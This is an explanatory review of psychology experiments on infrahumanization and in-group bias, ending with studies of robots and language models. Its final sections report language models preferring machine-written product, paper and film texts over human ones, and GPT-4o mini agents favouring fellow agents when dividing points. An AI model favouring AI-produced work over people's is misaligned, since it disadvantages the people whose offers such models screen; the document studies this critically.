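Two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States in 2005, Cuddy, Rock and Norton handed out 238 questionnaires to commuters at a New Jersey railway station for *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2007). They analysed replies from 62 White people and 29 Black and Latino people. Each read an invented news story about a mother whose two-year-old son was missing. The mother and son were either Tanesha and Tyrell Johnson, names that Americans associate with Black families, or Amanda and Joshua Johnson, names they associate with White families.

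Participants rated how strongly the mother felt seven secondary emotions, such as grief, anguish and remorse, and seven primary ones, such as fear, panic and rage. All the emotions were unpleasant, since nobody would expect her to feel hope or joy. The researchers gave more weight to the emotions that other people had rated as more uniquely human.

| Secondary emotions inferred | Black mother | White mother |
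|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino participants | 1.77 | 1.37 |
| White participants | 1.60 | 1.67 |

Across all participants, people inferred less secondary emotion in a mother of another race (p = 0.02), but made no such distinction for primary emotions. When the researchers adjusted the secondary ratings for the primary ones, the result was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Most of the difference comes from the 29 Black and Latino participants, whose two averages differ by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Cuddy and colleagues set out to explain why middle-class White Americans had responded so weakly to Black victims, but the difference among their White participants was only about 0.15 standard deviations and not significant. Black and Latino participants may also have had good reason to think that Tanesha felt more anguish, because they had watched the authorities fail people like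 her for two weeks.

Participants then said whether they intended to volunteer for hurricane relief. Those who inferred more secondary emotion were more likely to say yes, while primary emotions made no difference. Cuddy and colleagues report that secondary emotions predicted willingness to help when people had read about a victim of another race, and Andrighetto et al. say this was true of both White and non-White Americans. The overall estimate is that each extra point on the secondary scale multiplied the odds of intending to volunteer by about seven, but it is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from barely more than one to over forty.

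This finding is a correlation between two answers on one questionnaire. Someone who sympathises with hurricane victims may both picture their grief vividly and plan to volunteer, without either causing the other. The analysis also covers only intended helping, and the researchers left out the eleven people who reported that they had already volunteered.

### Making a disliked group seem more human

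To test whether seeing a group as less human causes discrimination, researchers have to change how human the group seems. Pereira, Vala and Leyens (2009), in *From infra-humanization to discrimination*, did this with Turkish people, whose country had applied to join the European Union. In 2006, only 28% of Europeans and 40% of Portuguese people favoured admitting Turkey.

In their first experiment, 105 students in Lisbon read a mock newspaper article. In the humanizing version, scientists had discovered that Turks, like other Europeans, express secondary emotions more readily than primary ones. In the infrahumanizing version, they had discovered that Turks express mainly primary emotions. A control group read about age and language learning. A different researcher then asked the students, supposedly for another study, about admitting Croatia, Romania and Turkey to the European Union. The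 students rated how far each country would undermine European values, customs and identity, which the researchers call symbolic threat. They also rated their willingness to join a group supporting the country's admission, collect signatures and text the European Commission, and the researchers treated low willingness as discrimination.

| Article | Opposition to Turkey (1–7) | Symbolic threat (1–7) |
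|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 3.89 | 3.30 |
| Control | 4.32 | 3.65 |
| Infrahumanizing | 4.45 | 3.74 |

Students who read the humanizing article opposed Turkey about 0.8 standard deviations less than those who read the infrahumanizing one. Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, the articles caused this difference. Almost all of it came from the humanizing article, since students who read that Turks lack secondary emotions opposed Turkey no more than the control group did. Perhaps these students already believed that Turks lack such emotions. Or the humanizing article may have reduced opposition because good news about Turks makes people like them more, whether or not it concerns their humanity. Pereira and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that the articles did not change how similar to the EU the students considered Turkey overall, but they did not measure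 how much the students liked Turks.

The researchers suggest that threat explains the effect. When they added symbolic threat to their model, the effect of the articles on opposition fell from 0.28 to 0.16 and was no longer significant. In a second experiment, with 80 students, they also varied which social norm was in mind by having half read a text praising equality and social justice and half read one praising merit and competition. The infrahumanizing article again produced more opposition than the humanizing one (3.83 against 3.22, about 0.45 standard deviations), and the norm did not significantly change this difference.

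The norm did change the role of threat. Among students who had read about equality, the infrahumanizing article increased feelings of threat by about one standard deviation, which accounted for their greater opposition. Among those who had read about merit, the article hardly affected threat but still increased opposition. Pereira and colleagues conclude that people who value equality need an excuse to discriminate, which threat provides, while people thinking about merit do not.

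This explanation is plausible, but the statistics don't fit it well. People usually look for an excuse once they already want to do something, so opposition should come before the feeling of threat. In the researchers' model, however, threat produces the opposition. They tested the reverse model and found that the article still had some effect on threat, but they never manipulated threat itself. They had also predicted that the infrahumanizing article would increase threat under both norms, but it did so only under the equality norm.

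Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behavior. They cite a meta-analysis in which negative attitudes correlated at 0.45 with intended discrimination and 0.36 with actual discrimination. Declining to campaign for Turkey is also a mild form of discrimination, since a student may have nothing against Turks and still not want to collect signatures.

### News that the out-group has helped

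Helping may also affect how people see the helper. In *From humanitarian aid to humanization*, Davies, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) told Americans about a natural disaster and asked how strongly Pakistanis would have felt the 14 emotions from the Katrina study. Some participants read that Pakistan had sent aid to the United States.

| Disaster and news | Secondary emotions (1–5) | Primary emotions (1–5) |
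|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, no mention of aid | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| Katrina, small amount of Pakistani aid | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Katrina, large amount of Pakistani aid | 2.67 | 2.27 |
| Hurricane Sandy, no mention of aid | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Sandy, Americans helped each other | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| Sandy, Pakistani aid | 2.75 | 2.35 |

Americans attributed more secondary emotions to Pakistanis after news of Pakistani aid, though the increase was only marginally significant when the amount of aid was large. Sending 60 doctors did not raise these attributions more than sending six. In the Sandy experiment, attributions of primary emotions also rose, by 0.44 points compared with 0.67 for secondary emotions, which means that much of the increase was not specific to uniquely human emotions. News of American aid after a flood in Pakistan made no significant difference.

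Davies and colleagues interpret the increase as reduced infrahumanization, but they also mention a simpler explanation. Participants were asked what Pakistanis felt after a hurricane in America, and they could have inferred that people whose country sent doctors probably felt some sorrow, without changing their minds about how human Pakistanis are. Scores on more open measures of dehumanization did not fall. In a 2012 study by Delgado and co-workers, Spanish participants attributed more secondary emotions to Ethiopians after reading that Ethiopians had helped during a famine in Somalia, so the effect can occur even when the help does not go to the participants' own group. None of these experiments tested whether people then treated the helpers better.

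### Helping when kindness is controlled

Most studies of infrahumanization used secondary emotions that sound kinder than the primary ones, and people may prefer to help those they think kind. Enock and Over (2022), in *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, tested this explanation in four experiments. In each of the first two, 200 right-wing British Christians rated how strongly either Christians or Muslims feel certain emotions, and then how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to donate to a food bank for struggling families of that religion. One experiment used the usual emotions, and the other sorted emotions by kindness. The last column shows how much willingness to help rose for each extra point of emotion attributed.

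| Experiment | Kind of emotion | Words | Change in willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasant secondary | admiration, compassion, empathy | 0.68 |
| 1 | Unpleasant secondary | remorse, grief, guilt | 0.61 |
| 1 | Pleasant primary | lust, surprise, desire | 0.28 |
| 1 | Unpleasant primary | rage, anger, panic | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 2 | Kind secondary | admiration, humility, optimism | 0.54 |
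| 2 | Unkind secondary | contempt, envy, resentment | −0.55 |
| 2 | Kind primary | contentment, joy, tenderness | 0.62 |
| 2 | Unkind primary | anger, frustration, irritation | −0.38 |

With the usual words, secondary emotions predicted willingness to help much better than primary ones did, as in the Katrina study. When the words were sorted by kindness, kind emotions predicted more willingness to help and unkind ones predicted less, whether the emotions were primary or secondary.

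These two experiments are correlational, like the Katrina study, and they undermine its conclusion. Commuters who thought a mother felt grief rather than rage may have wanted to help because grief draws more sympathy, not because it is more human. This is still a conjecture, since nobody has repeated the Katrina study with unkind secondary emotions.

The other two experiments manipulated the emotions. In one, 130 people read four imaginary e-mails from colleagues and neighbours who expressed certain emotions and asked for a favour. "Alex", for example, had been refused a promotion, and reacted with admiration, humility and optimism in one version and with contempt, resentment and envy in another. Willingness to help averaged 61.1 for kind emotions and 33.5 for unkind ones, but 45.7 for secondary emotions and 48.8 for primary ones. Secondary emotions gave no advantage even among the kind e-mails,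 where off-putting contempt could not have hidden a subtler effect. This experiment bears most directly on the intentions that Vaes and colleagues measured in 2002.

The last experiment added groups by having another 130 right-wing Christians, all of whom had voted for Brexit, read e-mails from either Christians or Muslims asking for help with a religious cause. They were more willing to help Christians, and again favoured senders who expressed kind emotions (64.1 against 33.9). Whether the emotion was uniquely human made no significant difference for either group. The theory predicts that a uniquely human emotion will help Christian senders more than Muslim ones, as it helped the university researcher more than the firm's in 2003. On the published averages, that earlier effect explains about 6% of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.06), and Enock and Over planned their sample to have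 an 80% chance of detecting one that size. Their failure to find it is therefore informative, though the groups were different and participants only said how they would respond to e-mails they knew were imaginary, whereas the Belgian academics wrote real replies.

Enock and Over did not test whether people copy or avoid someone who expresses secondary emotions, so those results from 2003 stand, with their existing weaknesses. They also did not test the effect of describing a whole group as more or less emotional, as Pereira and colleagues did, but kindness could matter there too. Pereira and colleagues balanced their emotion words for valence but not for kindness, and their article gave love and shame as examples of secondary emotions and fear and joy as examples of primary ones. A better test would tell students that Turks are especially prone to contempt, envy and resentment. If opposition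 to Turkey still fell, the students would be responding to humanness, whereas a rise would mean they were responding to how nice Turks seemed.

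## Whether being sorted into groups is enough

When people judge real groups, stereotypes, old quarrels and real differences can all affect their answers. To test whether group membership alone can cause infrahumanization, psychologists use minimal groups, which they create arbitrarily in the laboratory and which have no history, contact or conflict.

### Favouring one stranger over another

Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and three colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1971. In one, schoolboys estimated how many dots appeared on a screen. In another, they chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The researchers told each boy that his answers had put him in one of two groups, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys. He knew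 only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give himself anything.

Most boys favoured their own group. One set of options ran from 7 points for the in-group boy and 1 for the out-group boy, through 13 points each, to 19 for the in-group boy and 25 for the out-group boy. The last option gave the in-group boy the most money, but many boys chose options nearer the other end, where he got less but still got more than the out-group boy.

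This shows in-group preference, not infrahumanization. A boy who gives a Kandinsky admirer one point may still think the admirer capable of remorse. If he handed out pleasant emotion words in the same way, he would give his own group more hope but also more pleasure, and his infrahumanization score would be about zero. People who say that sorting is enough could therefore mean any of three things.

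| Claim: sorting people into groups is enough to make them... | Result needed |
|---|---|
| prefer their in-group | the in-group gets more money, praise or pleasant words |
| see less emotion in the out-group | the out-group gets fewer emotions of every kind, including unpleasant ones |
| infrahumanize the out-group | the gap is larger for secondary emotions than for primary ones |

The evidence for preference for one's own group is strong. *Effects of minimal grouping on implicit prejudice, infrahumanization, and neural processing* (Simon and Gutsell, 2019) lists studies that found it in how people divide rewards, how quickly they sort words, and how well they attend to and recognise faces. The other two claims need separate evidence.

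### Random groups, colours and careers

Leyens and several of his co-workers did not expect minimal groups to infrahumanize each other. Demoulin, Cortes and colleagues proposed in *The role of in-group identification in infra-humanization* (2009) that people infrahumanize an out-group only when the division between the groups is meaningful to them. They assigned some participants to a group at random and let others choose one based on the colour they preferred or the type of career they wanted.

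Participants infrahumanized the out-group only when the groups had a meaningful basis. Those in random groups favoured their own group but did not infrahumanize the other. Demoulin and colleagues conclude that knowing one belongs to a group is enough for favouritism but not for infrahumanization, and that the two are therefore different.

The result for random groups is weak evidence, however. Simon and Gutsell point out that the test of minimal groups had only 16 participants. With so few people, an experiment can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.75 standard deviations. Favouritism may also be easier to detect than infrahumanization, because a participant who divides rewards can favour the in-group slightly, whereas one who picks words must either tick "hope" or leave it blank. So infrahumanization may have been present in the random groups but too small to detect.

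The emotion words also seem to have been all pleasant, because Simon and Gutsell used only pleasant emotions to stay close to this experiment. In-group preference could therefore have contributed to the result for colours and careers, particularly if the secondary words were more flattering than the primary ones.

It is also unclear what made the groups meaningful. Unlike people in the random groups, the others had chosen their group, and choosing something can itself make people attached to it. Careers also come with stereotypes, so a student who wants to be a nurse may expect future nurses to feel more tenderness than future accountants without denying anyone's humanity.

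Colour preference is a better test because it comes with few stereotypes. Louceiro (2015) reports in *Dehumanization revisited* that it was enough to produce the effect. If so, a group needs very little meaning for infrahumanization to occur. The use of colour preference also explains why later researchers describe the same experiment in opposite ways. Prazienkova (2013), in *Cognitive Determinants of Infra-Humanization*, cites it as evidence that infrahumanization occurs even in minimal groups. She is right by Tajfel's standards, since some of the boys he studied believed they had been grouped by their taste in paintings. But Demoulin and colleagues count a shared preference as meaningful, and use "mere categorization" only for groups that people know to be random.

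### Identification without essences

Demoulin and colleagues also tested why meaningful groups have this effect. They expected participants to identify more with these groups and to see their members as sharing an underlying essence. In their statistical analysis, identification accounted for the difference in infrahumanization between random and meaningful groups, but belief in a shared essence did not.

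This fits the earlier finding that people who identify more with their nation tend to infrahumanize more. But the theory begins with essences, and if belief in an essence does not account for the effect, the theory loses part of its explanation for why attachment to a group should affect emotions in particular. A simpler account, in which people say nicer things about groups they care about, requires only that people identify with the group.

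Neither conclusion is secure, because the researchers measured identification and essentialism rather than manipulating them. People may also find it hard to answer questions about the essence of a group of people who like blue, and a poor measure of essentialism would explain little even if essentialism mattered.

### Asteroids and Comets

Simon and Gutsell ran a larger test at Brandeis University. They told White students that they belonged to one of two groups, the Asteroids or the Comets, and photographed them. Each student then had three minutes to memorise 16 men's faces, eight in each group, with the student's own photograph added to the in-group. Four of the faces in each group were Black and four were White, so students could not infer membership from race. The computer assigned the faces to groups separately for each student.

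Students practised until they could sort the faces, and the researchers excluded those who got fewer than 70% right. After this and other exclusions, 62 of the 75 students remained, slightly below the planned 65. The procedure controls well for familiarity, because students studied the faces in both groups for the same length of time. It also made the groups more vivid than Tajfel's, because students saw their own face among the in-group.

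Students read 20 words for each group and picked all the ones they thought were characteristic of it. The list contained three secondary emotions (tenderness, love and hope), three primary ones (happiness, surprise and pleasure) and 14 filler words. On average, students picked 0.77 secondary emotions for the in-group and 0.53 for the out-group. Simon and Gutsell had registered this prediction in advance, and they conclude that participants infrahumanized a minimal out-group "for the first time".

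| Comparison | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| In-group and out-group, all emotions | 4.81 | .032 |
| In-group and out-group, secondary emotions | 4.67 | .035 |
| In-group and out-group, primary emotions | not given | .13 |
| Size of the gap, secondary and primary emotions | 0.14 | .71 |

Only the last row tests the infrahumanization score, which did not differ significantly from zero. The gap was significant for secondary emotions but not for primary ones, but this does not mean that the two gaps differed. The p-value was just under the conventional limit of .05 for secondary emotions and some way above it for primary ones, which can easily happen when two gaps are about the same size.

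The test result implies that the average score was about 0.05 standard deviations from zero. With 62 people, the margin of error is about 0.25 on either side. This rules out a large effect like the one that first convinced many researchers, but not a small one.

Simon and Gutsell concede that the students may have attributed fewer emotions of all kinds to the out-group. They defend their conclusion by citing another study that relied on the gap in secondary emotions, even though it did not differ significantly from the gap in primary emotions. But a gap in secondary emotions alone is not enough to show infrahumanization, and these students seem to have attributed fewer emotions of both kinds to the out-group.

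Even that is uncertain, because all six emotions were pleasant. If the list had included anger, shame and contempt, the students might have given more of these to the out-group, and the overall shortfall would have disappeared. So the word-picking task firmly supports only the claim about preference.

### Linking faces with human and animal words

The same students also took three versions of the Implicit Association Test with the faces they had memorised. One version paired the groups with human-related words such as "culture", "society" and "mind", and animal-related words such as "instinct", "nature" and "bodies". The researchers scored each test with D, the difference in a person's average response times divided by how much that person's times vary.

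| What the in-group went with | D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human words rather than animal words | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Positive words rather than negative words | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Self rather than others | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |

Students were faster when in-group faces shared a key with human words and out-group faces with animal words. This doesn't seem to be only because they liked their own group more and found "culture" and "mind" more pleasant than "instinct" and "bodies". Students who linked their group more strongly with positive words did not link it more strongly with human words (r = −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.24). The method can detect a connection between two tests, since scores on the positive–negative and self–other tests did correlate (r = 0.51), but noise in the test could still hide a weak connection.

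The result is less clearly related to emotions. Simon and Gutsell expected the human–animal test to agree with the word-picking task, and on average both favoured the in-group. But students who linked the out-group more strongly with animals did not pick fewer secondary emotions for it (r = −0.02). Students who identified more with their new group showed a stronger preference for its faces (r = 0.35), but not a stronger human–animal effect (r = 0.03). If identification drives infrahumanization, as Demoulin and colleagues found, it should have strengthened that effect as well.

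Race made no significant difference to the human–animal or positive–negative results. Simon and Gutsell caution that this doesn't prove that the new groups overrode racial bias, since nobody had to sort the faces by race. The students' early brain responses also differed by the race of the face but not by its group, so they provide no evidence that people perceive members of a minimal out-group differently from the start.

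### Tests with better word lists

Enock and colleagues found no sign of infrahumanization in their minimal-group experiment. The experiment tests whether sorting is enough more directly than Simon and Gutsell's word-picking task, which used pleasant words. But Demoulin and colleagues would also predict this result, as long as the participants did not find the groups meaningful. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that sorting is enough, but it does not settle whether infrahumanization needs meaningful groups or does not exist at all.

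In *On Low-Status Groups*, Miranda (2014) used unpleasant emotions as well as pleasant ones. Psychology students in Portugal took a fake test in which they responded to invented words. They were then told that an international agency had used the results to place them in a work group. Each student read descriptions that portrayed this group and another as either competent or incompetent and either warm or cold. One description of a warm but incompetent in-group said its members were easygoing and helpful, but planned badly and often missed deadlines.

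The 110 students whose answers Miranda analysed then picked emotions for each group from a list of 16. Pre-tests had shown that the primary and secondary words were equally desirable. Overall, the students showed no infrahumanization. If anything, the in-group's advantage was larger for primary emotions than for secondary ones, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .097).

The results depended on how the description portrayed the student's own group. The next table shows the difference between the average number of words picked for the in-group and the out-group.

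| Description of the in-group | Secondary gap | Primary gap | Infrahumanization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Less competent | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.40 |

Miranda concludes that people infrahumanize others only if they think their own group is competent. Students in competent groups attributed significantly more secondary emotions to the in-group than to the out-group (p = .016), and about as many primary emotions to each. Miranda also calls the difference between these two gaps significant, but its p-value of .07 misses the usual .05 threshold.

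The score differed significantly between students in competent and less competent groups (p = .037), but about three-quarters of that difference comes from primary emotions, which students in less competent groups gave mainly to themselves. Perhaps they assumed that "easygoing" people are cheerful, and so picked words like "pleasure." The description of the out-group had no such effect, which is surprising if the bias consists of denying something to the out-group.

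Miranda's experiment is more useful as evidence about emotion in general. Students picked more emotions, especially primary ones, for their in-group, and Miranda reports that this did not depend on whether the emotions were desirable. If they had been favoring their in-group, they would have given the undesirable emotions to the out-group. Perhaps people imagine members of their own group more fully, and so credit them with more feelings of every kind. The experiment shows what can happen in newly invented groups, but because those groups came with detailed descriptions, it doesn't show whether a label alone would have the same effect.

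### Status, power and teamwork

Other experiments with minimal groups have measured humanity without emotions. Louceiro summarises a 2012 study by Capozza and colleagues in which only members of a high-status group linked their in-group with humanity and the out-group with animals. This agrees with Miranda's finding on competence, since people tend to regard high-status groups as competent. It is also a problem for the original theory, which predicted that people of low status would claim full humanity as readily as anyone else.

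Miranda suspected that people in low-status groups need some power before they will see a high-status group as less human. In a small experiment, she gave some members of a low-status minimal group control over what happened to the other group. She measured how human they considered each group with the same correlation method as Vaes. Participants with power rated the out-group as less human than participants without power did (−0.10 against 0.13). But they rated their own group about the same, at −0.08, so they showed no bias in its favour.

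The results were different with real groups. Miranda told Italian psychology students that their faculty's opinions would count for either 80% or 20% of a university decision, and the medical students' opinions for the rest. Psychology students who were told 80% rated their own group as more human than medical students (0.11 against −0.03). She suggests that people did not care enough about a group they had just joined to see it as especially human. This is plausible, but psychology and medical students also differ in what they study, and people may well think psychologists have more of the traits that make humans unusual.

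Louceiro tested whether social ties between minimal groups would affect infrahumanization. She showed 100 people in Portugal pairs of paintings and told each person that they had mostly preferred one of two painters. Participants then expected to build a small city on a computer with someone from the group that preferred the other painter. Depending on the condition, the two were to share everything, return favours equally, trade materials or work alone.

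Participants grouped only by a supposed taste in art rated their in-group as more human than the out-group. The scores on a combined measure were 5.72 and 5.07, a clear effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, and the kind of tie made no significant difference. Participants also picked more human-related words for the in-group (5.81 against 5.09) and more animal-related words for the out-group (3.35 against 2.58).

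Two features of the experiment make it hard to interpret. Before rating the groups, participants had to guess which personal characteristics lead people to prefer one painter to the other. This invited them to invent a stereotype, so the groups were no longer quite minimal. Participants also had a much more favourable attitude towards their own group, and this may partly explain their humanness ratings, since one question asked whether the group's members were "refined and cultured". The experiment shows that people readily describe a new in-group as more human, but it did not measure whether they think its members feel more remorse or hope.

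### Without conflict and without meaning

Leyens and his co-workers held from the start that infrahumanization does not require conflict. Groups at peace can still mean a great deal to their members, like the French and Germans whom Rohmann and colleagues studied. Finding infrahumanization in such groups shows that conflict is unnecessary, but it does not show whether a group label alone is enough.

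Random groups lack both conflict and meaning, so if their members do not infrahumanize the other group, either absence could be the reason. Groups based on colour preference help to separate the two explanations because they have some meaning but no conflict, since people who prefer blue have no quarrel with people who prefer red. If such groups do infrahumanize each other, as Louceiro reports of the 2009 experiment, then the lack of meaning prevents the effect in random groups.

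But meaning does not seem to be sufficient either. Miranda's students believed that a test had matched them with people like themselves, and they identified fairly strongly with their group, averaging 5.05 out of 7. These groups should have been meaningful by the standards of Demoulin and colleagues, yet the students as a whole did not infrahumanize. Leyens later described identification as necessary but not sufficient, since people who are attached to their group still infrahumanize some out-groups and not others.

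A clearer test would assign everyone at random, tell half of them that the assignment was random, and tell the rest that the groups reflected their personalities. The two halves would then differ in what they thought the groups meant, but not in choice, career or stereotype. The emotion words would need to be balanced for both pleasantness and kindness. Each half would need about 200 people, three times as many as Simon and Gutsell tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting an infrahumanization score of 0.2 standard deviations.

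### Learning about two groups from outside

Prazienkova suggests that people may see one group as less human than another without belonging to either. She bases this on illusory correlation, in which people see a link between two unrelated things. Suppose someone reads 24 descriptions of members of one group and 12 of members of another, and two-thirds of each set mention a uniquely human characteristic. The descriptions present the groups as equally human, but the reader may remember one as less human than the other.

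According to psychologist John Kruschke's attention theory, people first learn the common features of the larger group, then look for whatever distinguishes the smaller one. In this example, the reader first links the larger group with human characteristics, which are the most common. When she turns to the smaller group, she pays more attention to the characteristics that humans share with animals, because she has not already linked them with the larger group. As a result, she sees the smaller group as less human.

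Prazienkova reports three experiments that support this account. In the first two, participants learned about new groups to which they did not belong. Outside the laboratory, most people get to know their own group first and meet more of its members. The order in which they learn about people could therefore be enough to make them link their own group with humanity, even without a wish to think well of themselves or a belief in essences.

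If this is right, belonging to a group matters mainly because it determines whom a person learns about first. But this explanation does not easily account for why the students in Simon and Gutsell's study linked their own group with human words, since they learned about both groups at the same time and from equal numbers of faces.

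## Experiments between people and machines

The groups described so far, real or invented, consisted of people. In the experiments below, either people judge robots or language models do the judging. None repeats the classic questionnaire with humans as one group and machines as the other.

### People judging robots

Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, tested whether people extend national loyalties to machines. As Jarrett (2012) describes in *Robot prejudice*, 78 German students saw the same pictures of a humanoid robot. Half read that it was named Armin and came from Germany, and the rest read that it was named Arman and came from a Turkish university.

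Students rated Armin as warmer than Arman and as having more of a mind. They also felt closer to Armin and were more willing to live with it. But they rated Armin's design higher too, although the pictures were identical, so they may simply have approved more of anything German. The in-group and out-group were also Germans and Turks rather than humans and machines. As Jarrett points out, the researchers did not measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people, so we don't know whether unprejudiced students would have answered the same way.

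Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *When a Robot's Group Membership Matters*, used minimal groups to remove the influence of nationality. They placed NAO, a small humanoid robot, in either the participant's own group or the other one. They used response times to measure how much participants anthropomorphized it, or attributed human qualities to it. Their word list contained ten primary emotions, ten secondary ones and unrelated words such as "butter" and "fence". Participants anthropomorphized NAO more, and rated it more favourably, when it belonged to their own group.

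The secondary emotions included contempt, bitterness and spitefulness as well as love and hope, so they were probably no more positive than the primary ones. But only 45 people took part, so if half of them saw NAO as an in-group member, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

Primary emotions also cannot serve as a control when people judge a robot. Few people expect a robot to feel fear, so attributing fear to one is as much a sign of anthropomorphism as attributing hope. In *Ascribing emotions to robots*, Spatola and Wudarczyk (2021) therefore examined whether attributions of both primary and secondary emotions predict how humanlike people find a robot.

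If Haslam is right that seeing someone as a machine means denying them warmth and emotion, people should deny robots both primary and secondary emotions. Fortunati et al. (2021) describe an earlier study in which Australian, Chinese and Italian respondents did roughly this, crediting robots with little mental capacity and even less emotion of either kind. If people deny robots both kinds equally, the infrahumanization score is zero, as in case B of the invented example, even though they credit robots with almost no inner life.

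### How language models complete "We are" and "They are"

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, using large collections of mostly human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 such models. Each model wrote 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and another program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

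The next table gives the differences in odds, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. For example, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, 93% higher odds for "We are" sentences mean that about 45% of those are positive.

| Who wrote the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the opening words | 93% | 115% |
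| People, in web text used to train models | 68% | 70% |
| Models, in real conversations with users | 80% | 57% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |

Of the 56 models given only the opening words, 52 wrote more favourably about "us" and 50 wrote more unfavourably about "them". Most were about as biased as the human writing.

The most likely explanation is that the models reproduce a pattern in their training text. To test this, Hu and colleagues further trained several older models on social media posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The difference in odds rose from 86% to 361% for positive sentences and from 83% to 550% for negative ones. They then deleted the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the posts and repeated the training with one small model. This left its biases at about their original level or lower.

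The political posts also show why loyalty is a poor description of what the models do. One model completed "They are" with an attack on Democrats after training on Republican posts, and with an attack on Trump supporters after training on Democratic posts. It continued whichever kind of text it was last trained on, with no consistent preference for either party.

The opening words also did not name a group. One model completed "We are" with a description of talented young people, so "we" referred to humans. The experiment therefore does not show that models treat other models as "us" and people as "them".

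Some of the difference may be unrelated to groups. People often write "We are" to introduce their company or club, which calls for positive language, while "They are" can refer to things such as shoes or software faults. Hu and colleagues found similar results with other openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe", so references to things are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But people may still use "we" more often when presenting themselves to others.

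Models with further training to follow instructions or satisfy users were generally less biased. These are the models most people use, but many of them could not sensibly complete "We are" on its own, so the researchers gave them a randomly chosen web sentence as context. This makes the comparison less exact. Among the few models that could handle both methods, the added context lowered the bias in some and raised it in others.

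### Choosing between human and machine writing

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had language models write their own versions. Five models then read each human version alongside a machine version and recommended one product, paper or film from the pair.

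Machine writing might simply be better, so the researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose, with six people judging each kind of text. The researchers told neither the models nor the assistants who had written each text. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Kind of text | Model that wrote it | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
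|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues measure bias as the gap between models' and people's preference for machine-written text. The gap is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions, but it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. They reason that people would notice any real advantage in the machine's text, so a stronger preference among models must have another cause. The researchers acknowledge that six people per kind of text is a small sample. These people may also have wanted different things from an advertisement, such as a personal touch, without being better judges of the product.

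The models also tended to choose whichever text came first. GPT-4, for example, picked the first film 73% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this habit cannot create a preference for machine writing, but it can hide one. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases, whoever wrote it, and in the other 20% picks the machine's text nine times out of ten. The overall share of machine texts is then

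0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A strong preference would look like a weak one.

These results do not show that models favour texts because a machine wrote them. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise machine writing. A model might favour wording like its own, whoever wrote it, because it has learned to produce such wording. The researchers also raise the possibility that human writing carries traces of the writer's class, race or nationality. If models react against those traces, the bias would be a familiar prejudice against certain groups of people rather than against humans in general.

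Simple group loyalty also does not explain the results for the two writers well. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions much more often than GPT-3.5's, although both writers are machines. Something in the writing must have mattered, unless GPT-3.5's texts were harder to recognise as machine-made. A better test would show models the same text labelled either "written by a person" or "written by an AI system". If the label changed their choices, style could not be the reason.

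The cause makes little difference to someone selling a bicycle with an advertisement she wrote herself. Laurito and colleagues warn that people who cannot afford a good writing model could lose out wherever other models screen offers. That would be discrimination in its effect, even if the model had no view of human nature.

### Sharing points with agents and humans

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment by replacing the schoolboys with 64 agents. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with its own personal description and a memory of earlier rounds. In one condition, the researchers divided the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, all 64 belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, although no real people took part.

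In each round, an agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table with two rows. It knew each recipient's group and could not give itself anything. When the recipients came from different groups, column 1 favoured the in-group most, column 7 gave both equal points, and column 13 favoured the out-group most. The table had three versions, which differed in what the out-group lost when the in-group gained.

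| Trade-off towards column 1 | Points in column 1 (in-group, out-group) | Average column when the others are agents | Average column when the others are "humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group gains 2, out-group loses 4 | 12, −21 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| In-group gains 1, out-group loses 1 | 18, 6 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| In-group gains 4, out-group loses 2 | 19, −14 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

As a baseline, agents also divided points between two members of the same group, and their average choices stayed between 6.47 and 7.05, close to an equal split. So agents favoured their own group when everyone was an agent, but not when the researchers described the other group as human. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two rows of one table, the bias moved to the other end, which rules out a habit of picking low-numbered columns.

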